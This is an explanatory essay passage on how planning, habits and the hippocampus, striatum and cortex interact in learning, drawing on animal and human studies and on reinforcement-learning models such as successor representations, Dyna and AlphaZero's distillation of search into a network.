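Amnesic patients have lost replay, but their prefrontal cortex is usually intact, so they can still reason about what is in front of them. Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, tested four men with damage to both hippocampi but normal scores on tests of executive function (planning and the control of thought). The men had to predict the weather from two shapes on a screen. The outcome always depended on a combination, either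 of shape and position, such as a triangle on the left, or of two shapes, such as a square with a star. Attending to a single shape or position could give at most 75% correct.

The patients did worse than healthy people but still learned something. When interviewed afterwards, they described the task in ways that matched the strategies researchers had inferred from their answers during the task. Their knowledge was therefore at least partly conscious, so we can't assume that everything an amnesic patient learns is a habit.

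For arbitrary rules, the prefrontal cortex could be a more important part of the teacher than the hippocampus. *Brenda Milner*, a review of the neuropsychologist's work on the frontal lobes, describes patients who had to learn which of six cards turned off each of six lamps. Patients who had lost tissue from one frontal lobe were badly impaired, while those who had lost tissue from one temporal lobe performed normally. But the temporal-lobe patients still had the hippocampus on the other side, and people may solve such a task by deliberate trial and error without forming a habit.

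Hippocampal damage seems to weaken planning. In 2019, Oliver Vikbladh and colleagues tested people who had lost part of one temporal lobe, including hippocampal tissue, in surgery for epilepsy. In a two-stage task much like Doody and colleagues' task with coloured shapes, these patients relied less on model-based choice than healthy people did. In 2017, Kevin Miller and colleagues found that rats also planned less in a two-stage task while their dorsal hippocampus was inactive. Planning weakened but did not disappear, so a patient like EP may have kept enough of it to think one step ahead.

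Search can add little when a single step leads to the reward. In EP's task, each choice had two options and the result followed at once, and a rat that presses a lever for food faces an equally simple problem. Similarly, Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero needed training targets from deep search in Sokoban but not in two video games. Nobody has shown that an amnesic patient can learn a fast policy for a problem like Sokoban or the smothered mate, in which the benefit of the first good move appears only several moves later.

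## Whether the striatum teaches the cortex or the cortex teaches the striatum

Patients and rats can form habits after damage to the hippocampus or to the goal-directed part of the striatum, but those that did still had most of their cortex and striatum, and either structure could train the other. One proposal is that the striatum learns from reward which action works, and the cortex stores that action through repetition. The opposite proposal is that the cortex learns a skill first and the striatum gradually takes it over.

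Neither proposal requires search. Planning depends partly on the prefrontal cortex, but the cortex can also learn from reward without working through any consequences. So if the cortex trains the striatum, that doesn't necessarily mean deliberation is training a habit.

### What each direction predicts

| | Striatum teaches cortex | Cortex teaches striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Where activity changes first | Striatum | Cortex |
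| Damage to the striatum before training | No learning | Learning, but the skill continues to need the cortex |
| Damage to the striatum after long practice | Skill survives | Skill is lost |
| Damage to the cortex before training | Learning, but the skill continues to need the striatum | No learning |
| Damage to the cortex after long practice | Skill is lost | Skill survives |

These predictions assume that the student can't learn without the teacher and that practice transfers the whole skill.

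Timing is the weakest of these tests. Suppose two unconnected regions learn from the same rewards, each by moving a stored value from 0 towards 1. If one has a learning rate of 0.5 and the other 0.1, the first reaches 0.97 after five rewards and the second only 0.41. Anyone recording from both would see the first region lead the second, although neither had taught the other.

### Monkeys learning which way to look

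The best-known evidence that the striatum teaches the cortex is a difference in the timing of their activity during learning. *Different time courses of learning-related activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum* (Pasupathy and Miller, 2005) describes an experiment in which two monkeys saw two unfamiliar pictures each day and learned by trial and error to look left after one and right after the other. Once a monkey had mastered the pairs, the experimenters swapped the directions without warning, and the monkey had to relearn them.

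The researchers recorded from 432 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 279 in the caudate, part of the striatum. They measured how soon after a picture appeared the activity in each region predicted the coming eye movement. Just after a swap, it did so only shortly before the eyes moved. In the caudate, the prediction then jumped to an earlier time and levelled off after about six correct trials. In the prefrontal cortex, it shifted gradually and levelled off after about 12. The monkeys' behaviour needed about 20 correct trials per picture to complete 95% of its improvement. (The trial numbers for the neurons are approximate, because the analysis combined eight trials at a time.)

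Pasupathy and Miller suggest that dopamine trains the striatum quickly, and that the striatum's output then trains slower connections in the prefrontal cortex. They also offer an alternative explanation, in which the two regions belong to separate learning systems and the monkeys relied on the prefrontal one because it handles reversals better.

Reversals seem to slow the change in prefrontal activity during learning. Cromer, Machon and Miller (2010), in *Rapid Association Learning in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, taught monkeys new pairs without reversing them, and prefrontal activity changed earlier and more suddenly than in reversal tasks, in step with the monkeys' improvement. The caudate's lead might therefore be much smaller when there is no old answer to suppress. In *Contributions of Lateral and Orbital Frontal Regions to Abstract Rule Acquisition*, by La Camera, Bouret and Richmond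 (2018), monkeys that had lost the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides learned a rule about "same" and "different" at a normal rate but were slow to learn its reversal.

The order of the two regions changed when monkeys had to learn general categories. In *Differences between Neural Activity in Prefrontal Cortex and Striatum during Learning*, Antzoulatos and Miller (2011) showed monkeys patterns of seven dots. Each category consisted of distorted versions of an original pattern that the monkeys never saw. The monkeys had to look left for one category and right for the other. Training began with one pattern per category, which a monkey could memorise. Each block then added more patterns, up to a pool of 256, so the monkey had to classify patterns it had never seen. The table shows how soon activity in each region predicted the eye movement after a new pattern appeared.

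| Stage | Striatum | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Learning single patterns | 131 ms | 822 ms |
| Learning the categories | 476 ms | 254 ms |
| Classifying new patterns accurately | 729 ms | 352 ms |

In the last stage, the monkeys classified about 94% of new patterns correctly at first sight. By then the prefrontal cortex can't have been copying its answer from the striatum, because the striatum's signal came later. It could still have learned the correct eye movements for a few patterns from the striatum early in training, and then generalised from them. But the recordings can't show whether a signal reflected the category or the planned eye movement, because each category always went with the same movement.

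### How repetition could copy a choice into the cortex

In 2007, Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed a way the striatum could train the cortex. In their theory, signals can travel from visual areas to the areas that prepare movements by two routes, a slow one through the striatum and a direct one within the cortex. Dopamine trains the slow route. The direct route learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Each time the slow route produces a response, the direct route's connections for that response grow a little stronger, until the direct route can produce the response before the slow route does.

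*The formation of habits in the neocortex under the implicit supervision of the basal ganglia* (Topalidou, Kase and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind, in which the cortex learns from every choice, whether or not a reward follows. (The basal ganglia are a group of structures that includes the striatum.) Suppose the striatum has learned to favour the better of two symbols and chooses it on 80 of 100 trials. If each choice adds 0.01 to the cortical connection for the chosen symbol, the better symbol's connection ends at 0.8 and the other's at 0.2. The cortex has acquired the right preference without any information about reward. If the striatum had favoured the worse symbol, the cortex would have learned to prefer that one instead.

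*The globus pallidus pars interna in goal-oriented and routine behaviors* (Piron, Kase and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two monkeys by injecting a drug that silenced the internal globus pallidus, a main output of the basal ganglia. The monkeys could no longer learn which of two new symbols brought more reward. With familiar symbols they chose as well as before, but more slowly. We would expect this pattern if the cortex had stored the familiar choices but needed the basal ganglia to learn new ones. The slowing suggests that the basal ganglia still help carry out familiar choices.

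The model also predicts that if an experimenter blocks the output before any learning, the monkey will choose at random, so both cortical connections will grow equally and the cortex will learn no preference. But rewards will still reach the striatum, which should learn which symbol is better even though the monkey's choices don't show it. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition between the Basal Ganglia and the Cortex* (Topalidou, Kase and colleagues, 2019) reports that an experiment with monkeys confirmed this hidden learning.

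Damage to the striatum is harder to interpret than a blocked output. *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices* describes a related model in which learning also passes to the cortex, but abnormal signals from diseased basal ganglia can still disrupt the choices stored there. A patient may therefore lose a skill after striatal damage even though the skill is stored elsewhere. The model predicts that cutting off the faulty output would improve performance, which may help explain why surgeons can treat Parkinson's disease by damaging the globus pallidus.

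### How songbirds correct their song

Songbirds provide the most detailed evidence that a basal ganglia circuit trains a motor pathway. A young zebra finch learns to copy an adult's song over several weeks. One pathway in its brain produces the song. A separate loop runs through the basal ganglia and thalamus to a forebrain area called LMAN, which sends signals into the song pathway. In 1984, Sarah Bottjer and colleagues found that damage to LMAN disrupts song in young birds still learning but has little effect on adult song.

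Adult birds can still adjust their song. In 2009, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee played a burst of noise whenever a bird sang one part of its song on the wrong side of a chosen pitch. Within hours, the bird shifted its pitch to avoid the noise. When they silenced LMAN, the pitch immediately moved back towards its earlier level, so the loop had been pushing the pitch away from the noise. The size of this push predicted how far the pitch that the song pathway produced without LMAN would shift by the next day.

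For example, suppose a bird raises its pitch by 20 hertz during the day, and silencing LMAN that evening removes all of the rise. If silencing LMAN the following evening leaves the pitch 20 hertz above its original level, the song pathway now produces the first day's correction without LMAN.

In 2012, Jonathan Charlesworth and colleagues blocked the loop's influence on the song pathway while birds heard the noise. The birds' pitch did not change during this training. As soon as the block ended, the pitch shifted in the right direction, without further practice. The loop had learned from songs it wasn't influencing, much as the striatum should in Topalidou and colleagues' model. The song pathway had apparently learned nothing by itself.

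This evidence is much stronger than a difference in timing, because the experimenters could measure the teacher's influence, remove it, and compare it with the student's later change. But the teacher in birds isn't purely striatal, because LMAN, the last stage of the teaching loop, resembles part of the cortex.

### A skill that no longer needs motor cortex

Some of the strongest evidence that the cortex teaches the striatum comes from rats. In 2015, Risa Kawai and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Over many sessions, each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements that filled the interval. The researchers then removed the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement, on both sides. The rats performed their old sequences on their first day back at the task, so they can't have relearned them through practice. Rats that lost the motor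 cortex before training never acquired such a sequence.

Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex tutors deeper brain structures, which can later produce the skill without it. Murray and Escola (2020), in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning in cortical and subcortical pathways*, describe later experiments with the same task, which suggest that the striatum is one of these structures. Rats need the motor part of the striatum and its input from the thalamus both to learn the skill and to perform it, but they need the striatum's input from the motor cortex only to learn it.

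Murray and Escola built a model to explain this difference. In the model, a neuron in the striatum adds a signal m from the cortex to a signal h from the thalamus and is active if the sum is above zero. The connections from the cortex learn quickly by correcting errors. The connections from the thalamus learn slowly by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens whatever response the neuron has just made.

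Suppose the neuron should be active at one moment in the skill. The cortical connections quickly learn to supply m = 1. If each repetition adds 0.1 to h, then h reaches 3 after 30 repetitions. The rat later learns other skills, which use the same cortical connections and change m from 1 to −1.

| | After one repetition | After 30 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs working | −0.9, wrong | 2, correct |
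| Without the cortex | 0.1, barely correct | 3, correct |
| Without the thalamus | −1, wrong | −1, wrong |

(In this simplified example, h stays fixed while the rat learns the other skills. In the full model it changes too, so a response practised only once is soon unreliable even without the cortical input.)

Practice therefore protects the skill from later learning and makes the cortical input unnecessary. The extra practice might produce no visible change, because the response was already correct after the first few repetitions. The model can also form a kind of habit. When the researchers changed the correct response after long practice, the version with Hebbian learning tended to keep producing the old one.

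Some combinations of a fast and a slow pathway don't transfer control. When both pathways in the model learned from reward, they produced the right response together, but the slow one couldn't produce it alone. Reward doesn't push the slow pathway to duplicate what the fast one already does, whereas a Hebbian rule makes it do so automatically.

### When motor cortex remains necessary

Some practised movements still require the motor cortex. In 2015, Jian-Zhong Guo and colleagues trained mice to reach for food pellets, then briefly silenced the motor cortex. The mice couldn't start a reach, and those already reaching stopped partway. Reaching requires finer control of the paw than pressing a lever, which may be one reason for the difference.

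Also in 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues found that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted the same kind of timed lever skill that survives its permanent removal. Suddenly silencing one area can disturb others that depend on its normal activity, and those areas may recover after permanent damage. The failure of a skill during a brief shutdown is therefore weak evidence that the silenced area stores it. Piron and colleagues' result is more informative, because their monkeys still chose accurately during a sudden shutdown.

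In 2024, Kevin Mizes and colleagues found that whether an animal still needs its motor cortex for a practised skill can also depend on what else it practises. They trained rats to press three levers in order. Some rats practised a single sequence until it was automatic, and could still perform it after losing the motor cortex. Others followed lights that indicated a different sequence each time, and they could no longer do this task after the same loss. A third group practised one automatic sequence alongside the flexible task, and these rats needed the motor cortex even for the automatic sequence. Repetition alone may not be enough to move a skill out of the cortex if the animal also has to produce the same movements flexibly.

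### A prefrontal network trained by reward

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that simple reward learning could produce a system that deliberates. They used a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next, to represent the prefrontal cortex and connected parts of the striatum and thalamus. At each step, the network received its last action and reward as inputs. Over many related tasks, reward prediction errors slowly changed the network's weights, as dopamine might change connections in the brain. After the researchers froze the weights, the network could still learn new tasks of the same kind because its activity kept track of what had happened so far.

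Suppose each task offers two levers, one that pays 75% of the time and one that pays 25%, and the better lever varies from task to task. If the left-hand lever pays nothing on the first try, the probability that it is the better one falls from 50% to 25%. A network that has learned how these tasks work should switch to the right-hand lever, even though it hasn't tried that lever in this task. A model-free learner with a low learning rate would hardly change its preference.

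Wang and colleagues also tested the network on a two-stage task like the one with coloured shapes that Doody and colleagues gave people. When an unusual route led to a reward, the network tended to choose next as a model-based learner would, although it had been trained with a model-free rule. Thomas Akam and colleagues had warned in 2015 that a learner with enough practice can produce this pattern without planning, using only a stored rule such as "if the blue place gave a reward last time, choose left". The network may have learned such a rule instead of a general ability to plan.

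Recordings from monkeys suggest that the prefrontal cortex and striatum differ in this kind of inference. *Dissociable functions of reward inference in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the striatum* describes experiments in which monkeys learned two sequences of pictures. Some prefrontal neurons treated all the pictures in a sequence as a group and could infer the reward for one picture from what followed another. Striatal neurons couldn't make this inference from one link in a sequence to the next. This fits Wang and colleagues' theory, although it doesn't show that dopamine taught the prefrontal neurons to make the inference.

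If the theory is right, model-free learning comes before deliberation and shapes it. Deliberation could still train habits afterwards, so the two kinds of teaching are compatible.

### Different tasks and different loops

*Time encoding migrates from prefrontal cortex to dorsal striatum during learning of a self-timed response duration task* reports the opposite order to that in Pasupathy and Miller's monkeys. As rats learned how long a response should last, the researchers could at first estimate elapsed time more accurately from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, and later from activity in the striatum. Silencing the prefrontal area impaired learning but not the learned behaviour, while silencing the striatum after training impaired performance.

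*Temporal Learning Among Prefrontal and Striatal Ensembles* (Emmons, Tunes-Chiuffa and colleagues, 2020) reports a mixed result. Seven rats that had learned to press a lever after 12 seconds had to learn a 3-second interval as well. On the 12-second trials, neurons in the frontal cortex then changed their firing less steadily over the interval than before, while neurons in the striatum fired as they had before. Over the next few days, striatal activity came to indicate elapsed time more accurately on the 3-second trials. In earlier experiments by the same group, silencing the frontal area weakened the timing signal in the striatum, and stimulating the connection between them restored it. The frontal cortex can therefore drive striatal activity from moment to moment, whether or not it teaches the striatum anything lasting.

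Recordings made only during training may also miss learning that happens between sessions. *Visuomotor learning promotes visually evoked activity in the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that mice improved suddenly at the start of one day's session, and that prefrontal responses to the pictures jumped at the same time. Much of the change had apparently taken place since the previous session.

The results for monkeys and rats conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different parts of the cortex and striatum. Pasupathy and Miller compared the prefrontal cortex in monkeys with the caudate, part of the goal-directed loop. Kawai and colleagues removed the motor cortex in rats, which connects with the part of the striatum tied to habits. The caudate could teach the prefrontal cortex while the motor cortex teaches the habit circuit. The tasks also required different kinds of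 learning. The monkeys already knew how to look left and right and had to learn when to do each, while the rats had to develop a new sequence of movements.

The models are more alike than the two directions of teaching suggest. In both Topalidou and colleagues' model and the reward-learning version of Murray and Escola's, reward changes the connections from cortex to striatum, and a Hebbian pathway stores the resulting choices. The main difference is where the choices are stored, which is within the cortex in Topalidou and colleagues' model and between the thalamus and striatum in Murray and Escola's.

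Neither model includes search. Piron and colleagues call the process that the basal ganglia support "deliberative", but in their model it chooses from learned values without working through consequences. But a Hebbian pathway would copy choices made by search just as well, because it stores whatever the animal does. If a chess player calculates the smothered mate and plays it often enough, such a pathway could store the move even without the reward of winning.

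An experiment like Piron and colleagues' could test whether repetition is enough to teach the cortex. The experimenter could block the output of the basal ganglia and guide a monkey to the better of two new symbols on most trials, for example by making the other one unavailable. If the monkey later preferred that symbol with the output still blocked, the cortex would have learned from the repeated choices, and it wouldn't matter whether the striatum, a deliberate search or the experimenter had selected them.

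## What is stored: action tendencies, values or predictive maps

A pathway that copies repeated choices stores a tendency to make those choices again, while a Dyna agent stores estimates of future reward. A student could also learn a predictive map, a table of how often the agent can expect to reach each later situation from the present one. After training, all three can lead to the same choice, but they keep different amounts of the teacher's reasoning and so can behave differently when something in the world changes.

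### One maze and three stores

Suppose a rat starts at a fork. The left turn leads through a west passage to a box of sugar worth 4, and the right turn leads through an east passage to a box of grain worth 3. The rat has worked this out by searching and has since turned left many times.

The simplest store holds only action probabilities, such as

π(left | fork) = 0.95 and π(right | fork) = 0.05

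A store of values holds Q(fork, left) = 4 and Q(fork, right) = 3, and the rat takes the action with the higher value.

The predictive map, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 as the successor representation, holds a number for each pair of states:

M(s, s′) = Σ γⁱ P(the agent is in s′ after i steps from s)

This is the sum that Mattar and Daw call need, stored for every possible starting point. As Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain, the agent gets the value of a state by combining the map with a separate list of rewards:

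V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the reward in state s′, and the sum runs over all states. The map can also have a row for each action. If we ignore discounting, the rat's map looks like this.

| Starting from | West passage | East passage | Sugar box | Grain box | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the fork | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Right at the fork | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
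| West passage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| East passage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The rat calculates the last column, which isn't stored in the map, when it has to choose. It multiplies each entry in a row by the reward in that place and adds up the results. This takes one quick calculation however long the route is. The map needs more memory than state values do, since a maze with 100 places has 100 state values but 10,000 map entries.

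A full model holds only single steps, which the rat has to join together by searching each time it chooses.

### What happens when rewards or routes change

Suppose the experimenter places the rat directly in the sugar box, where it finds that the sugar has spoiled. A rat with a predictive map changes one number in its list of rewards, from 4 to 0. The map then gives 0 for turning left and 3 for turning right, so the rat turns right the next time it reaches the fork. A rat with stored values still has a 4 for turning left.

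Now suppose the sugar is still good, but the experimenter swaps the exits of the two passages. The rat learns this by starting in each passage and walking through to the box. The west passage's row in the map now predicts grain, but the row for turning left still predicts sugar because the rat has not turned left since the swap. So the rat turns left and gets the grain.

Offline rehearsal can correct the outdated rows. The map's learning rule resembles the one for stored values:

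M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γ M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

where M(s, ·) is the whole row for s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for s itself and 0 everywhere else. With a learning rate of 1, rehearsing the left turn copies the west passage's new row into the row for turning left, whose value falls to 3. Rehearsing the right turn raises its value to 4.

The table shows which way the rat turns at the fork after each change. Turning right is now better in both cases. "After rehearsal" means after as much rehearsal as the store needs.

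| What the rat stores | Sugar spoiled, before rehearsal | Sugar spoiled, after rehearsal | Exits swapped, before rehearsal | Exits swapped, after rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action tendencies | Left | Left, unless it rehearses the new choice | Left | Left, unless it rehearses the new choice |
| Values | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Predictive map | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| Full model | Right | Right | Right | Right |

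Rehearsing old runs would only strengthen the rat's tendency to turn left. To change that tendency, the rat would have to search during the rest, find that turning right is now better, and train on that result.

The outcome devaluation test changes only a reward, so an animal with a predictive map can pass it without searching or rehearsing. To tell whether an animal has a predictive map or a full model, experimenters also need to change a route.

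### Updating the map by replay

Russek and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated mazes. An agent that updated its map only from real steps found the shortest path to a newly placed reward. When a barrier blocked its usual path, the agent learned about the barrier from the square beside it, but still headed for the blocked path when it set out from the starting point. No choice of learning rates or other settings made it pass this test.

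Another weakness of a predictive map is that it depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose the east passage has a side door to an empty box, which the rat looked into once and has avoided ever since. The map's row for turning right has a 0 for that box. If the experimenter then puts food worth 10 there and shows it to the rat, the map multiplies the 10 by 0, and turning right still seems worth only 3. Researchers call this test policy revaluation, because the rat can benefit from the new reward only by changing what it does further along the route.

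Russek and colleagues' solution, SR-Dyna, stores each real step and replays a random sample of them between decisions. Each replay updates the map as if the agent would next take the best action under the current rewards, even if it took a different one at the time. In the example, after replaying the right turn, the map would predict that the agent goes on to the side door, and the value of turning right would rise to 10. With 10,000 replayed steps, the simulated agent solved the policy test as well as a full planner did. It also solved the barrier test.

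SR-Dyna and ordinary Dyna behave differently when there is too little time to replay. Ordinary Dyna then fails every kind of revaluation, while SR-Dyna can still adapt to changed rewards. If people use a predictive map, taking away their rest should therefore hurt their performance more after a change of route than after a change of reward.

Existing experiments on rest don't settle what is stored. In the thief game that Momennejad, Otto and colleagues studied in 2018, only the rewards changed, so people with a complete predictive map should not have needed rehearsal to adjust their choices. Yet people who reactivated the first stage of the game more during the rests changed their choices more. This fits stored values better than a map, although people with an incomplete map might also have used the rests to complete it.

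Russek and colleagues also suggest that the dorsomedial striatum may learn values from a predictive map in the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex, while the dorsolateral striatum may learn them from the present situation alone. Rats with dorsomedial damage would then ignore devaluation because they had lost the values based on the map, and they might still have some ability to plan. This possibility makes their behavior weaker evidence for habits learned without search.

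### Evidence that people use a predictive map

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested how people adapt to changes in rewards and in transitions between states. Participants learned which sequences of states led to rewards. They then relearned only the later part of the sequences, where either the rewards or the transitions had changed, and were tested again at the starting point. They adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. Neither stored values nor a full model explains this difference by itself, because people using only stored values should fail to adapt to either change, while people using a full model should adapt to both.

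But a planner could produce the same difference if it learned about rewards faster than it learned about transitions. Policy revaluation can test this explanation because it changes only a reward. A planner that learns quickly about rewards should do well, while someone relying on an ordinary predictive map should do badly. In their second experiment, Momennejad and colleagues found that people did worse in policy revaluation than after an ordinary change of reward, as expected if they relied on a predictive map.

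A larger experiment matched the main result but not the policy result. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), people looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment with ten states and four routes. They had 24 trials to learn the best route. The next nine trials started partway along a route, where something had changed. In the last five trials, they started from the beginning again and chose a route without seeing what it earned.

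The main analysis covered 130 people who drank little alcohol and had learned the original best route. Their estimated odds of abandoning that route were about 1,190 times higher after a change of reward than after a change of transitions. Ratios this extreme can arise when most people switch either nearly always or nearly never. After a change of transitions, people switched no more often than in a control condition where the old route was still the best. But in the policy condition, they did about as well as after an ordinary change of reward.

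This pattern rules out the usual predictive map, but Musial and colleagues propose one based on the assumption that later choices are random. In the maze with the side door, this map would record that half of all right turns end in the side box and half in the grain box. After the rat finds the food worth 10, turning right is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 6.5, more than the 4 for turning left. A rat using this map can therefore adapt to the new reward, but still not to swapped exits.

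A planner that learns slowly about transitions also fits the pattern. Musial and colleagues prefer the random-choice map for two reasons. A simplified version that tracks only a few important states fitted people's choices slightly better than the planner did, and adding some influence from ordinary stored values improved the fit further. People also answered faster after a change of transitions (529 milliseconds on average) than after a change of reward (576 milliseconds), which would be surprising if they were planning each route. But the researchers devised the random-choice map after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the data can't exclude the planner.

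Another version of the task was set in a virtual bar, where people collected drinks instead of cash. Both heavy and light drinkers seemed to rely less on a map there and more on stored values. The same person may therefore use different stores in different settings.

### Where a map could come from

Recordings from the hippocampus offer another kind of evidence. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) points out that the activity of place cells depends on rewards and the animal's usual behaviour as well as its location. A column of the map would depend on the same things. For example, the sugar-box column in the rat's map has a 1 wherever the rat is on its way to the sugar. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* (Mehrotra and Dubé, 2023) adds that place fields cluster around rewarded spots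 and change shape near barriers, as such columns would. The resemblance doesn't show that animals multiply these patterns by rewards when they choose.

It is also unclear what signal trains the map. Its learning rule needs a separate error for each possible later state, but a dopamine burst is usually thought to carry a single error about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. Dopamine could therefore help the brain learn what follows what. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, however, states that it is unknown how people acquire such a map.

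### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits store neither values nor predictions. In their computer model, performing an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to perform it there again. A simple form of the rule is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ c(a) − H(s, a) ]

where H is the strength of the habit, and c(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the others. The rule contains no reward. In the long run, H approaches the proportion of times that the agent has recently taken the action.

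Suppose the rat's habit strengths start at 0 and α is 0.05. If the rat's search leads it to turn left 60 times, the habit strength for turning left rises to 0.95. The reason for the turns makes no difference, as with the cortical pathway in Topalidou and colleagues' model. Deliberate choices can therefore train a habit even though no value passes from the search to the habit.

If the sugar then spoils, further left turns keep the habit strong, but they would soon correct a stored value. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) likewise reports that if habits rested mainly on values, learning an outcome's new value should be enough to change them. In the example, the rat must deliberately turn right 14 times before the habit of turning right becomes stronger than the habit of turning left.

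The idea that repetition alone strengthens behaviour is more than a century old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who proposed a law of exercise, about repetition, alongside his better-known law of effect, about reward. The idea is hard to test because people usually repeat actions that are rewarded, so repetition and reward increase together.

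In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of the response's value. More frequent choices during training led to stronger habits at test, and these habits were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* modelled people's responses and likewise found that habitual sequences grew stronger with repetition.

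Some stored preferences do seem to contain value. In Doody and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of irrelevant shapes rose or fell depending on whether the accompanying colour was the right choice. Repetition can't explain this, because people had chosen the shape in either case. Yet those ratings didn't lead people to choose the shapes again, so people might store values and habits separately.

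Value-free habits support only a limited version of the claim that search teaches fast policies. The rule strengthens actions the agent performs, so a chess player who calculates the smothered mate but plays another move would strengthen the other move. Imagined moves might count as weak repetitions, but these experiments didn't test that.

### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

A brain that learns habits by repetition could use an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. This is the bracketed term in the rule above. Suppose a mouse has turned left half the time after hearing a sound. If it turns left the next time, the error is 0.5. Once it turns left nine times in ten, the error for another left turn is 0.1.

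Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Their mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to a left or right port for a reward. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It didn't respond to the sound and hardly responded to the reward.

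The signal changed as an action prediction error should. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved didn't account for the decline. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal for the same movement grew again. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected didn't significantly change the signal, although it did change dopamine in the ventral striatum.

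To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while mice were making a choice. The mice then became biased towards that choice. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect, and neither did stimulation of the ventral striatum during the choice. Mice that had lost the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never performed as well as the others.

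Action prediction errors alone can't teach a mouse the correct response, because a mouse that begins by guessing would strengthen correct and incorrect responses alike. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward prediction errors first make the correct response more common, and action prediction errors then help to stabilize it. The value-free store therefore needs a teacher, which in this task was reward learning. Search would have had little to contribute, because the mice only had to link a sound to a single movement. Since action prediction errors seem to depend on the action and not on its value, they should also strengthen actions chosen by planning, but this has yet to be tested.

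### How much of the teacher's reasons each store keeps

Machine-learning researchers can decide which results of a search to keep. AlphaZero's network stores both a policy and a value, and neither can replace the other. The policy alone doesn't indicate whether a position is winning, and to choose a move from position values alone, the program needs the rules of the game to work out which position each move leads to.

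AlphaZero discards the search tree, including the opponent's replies that made a move good or bad. The visit shares it keeps are an imperfect record of what the search found. In the earlier example with three moves, move C had a higher average value than A (0.44 against 0.24), but A received twice as many visits because the network had given it a higher probability before the search began. Training a network on those shares doesn't separate the search's effect on A's share from the effect of that initial probability.

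Action values would have preserved the ranking of the moves, and in Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiments they were better training targets than the best move alone. But they don't record why a move is good. A value of 0.44 could describe a safe advantage or a gamble that usually works.

The rat turned left because the west passage leads to sugar, and sugar is worth more than grain. A habit keeps only the left turn. Stored values also keep how much better that turn was, which helps the rat decide whether to still go left when there is a small obstacle in the way. The predictive map keeps the link between turning left and sugar separate from what sugar is worth, but it doesn't keep the individual steps in a form that the rat can rearrange.

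## Where an agent's goals reside after distillation

A rat with a predictive map can adopt a new goal by changing one number in its list of rewards. AlphaZero has no such list. Its programmers state the goal once, in the rule that scores a finished game, and training fits the network's values and move probabilities to that rule. We can find out how much of the goal is in the network by changing the rule after training.

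### Reversing the rule for winning

AlphaZero uses the scoring rule to evaluate any finished game that the tree reaches during a search, and to set the value target after each training game. The rule affects the move probabilities only through the search.

Suppose programmers change the rules in a fully trained program so that a player wins by getting checkmated, but leave the network unchanged. In the position below, move A gives checkmate, B keeps up a strong attack, and C exposes the program's own king.

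| Move | Network's prior | One-move search, old rule | One-move search, new rule | True value, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

The network without search still plays A and loses at once. A search that follows every line to the end of the game plays C, the best move under the new rule. A search that stops after one move plays B. It rejects A, which is checkmate, because it scores finished games by the new rule, but it scores B and C with values the network learned in ordinary chess. Such a program would build up winning attacks and then avoid checkmate.

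A deeper search would take the new goal into account sooner, but it would still rely on the old goal beyond the last move it searched. No program can search every line of chess to the end, except in some endgames. A short search also stays close to the network's prior, which favours moves that served the old goal.

A stored value depends on how the players will behave as well as on what counts as winning, so reversing the sign of a chess network's value output wouldn't adapt it to a game in which both players try to get checkmated. The reversed value predicts how the game would be scored under the new rule if both players kept playing ordinary chess.

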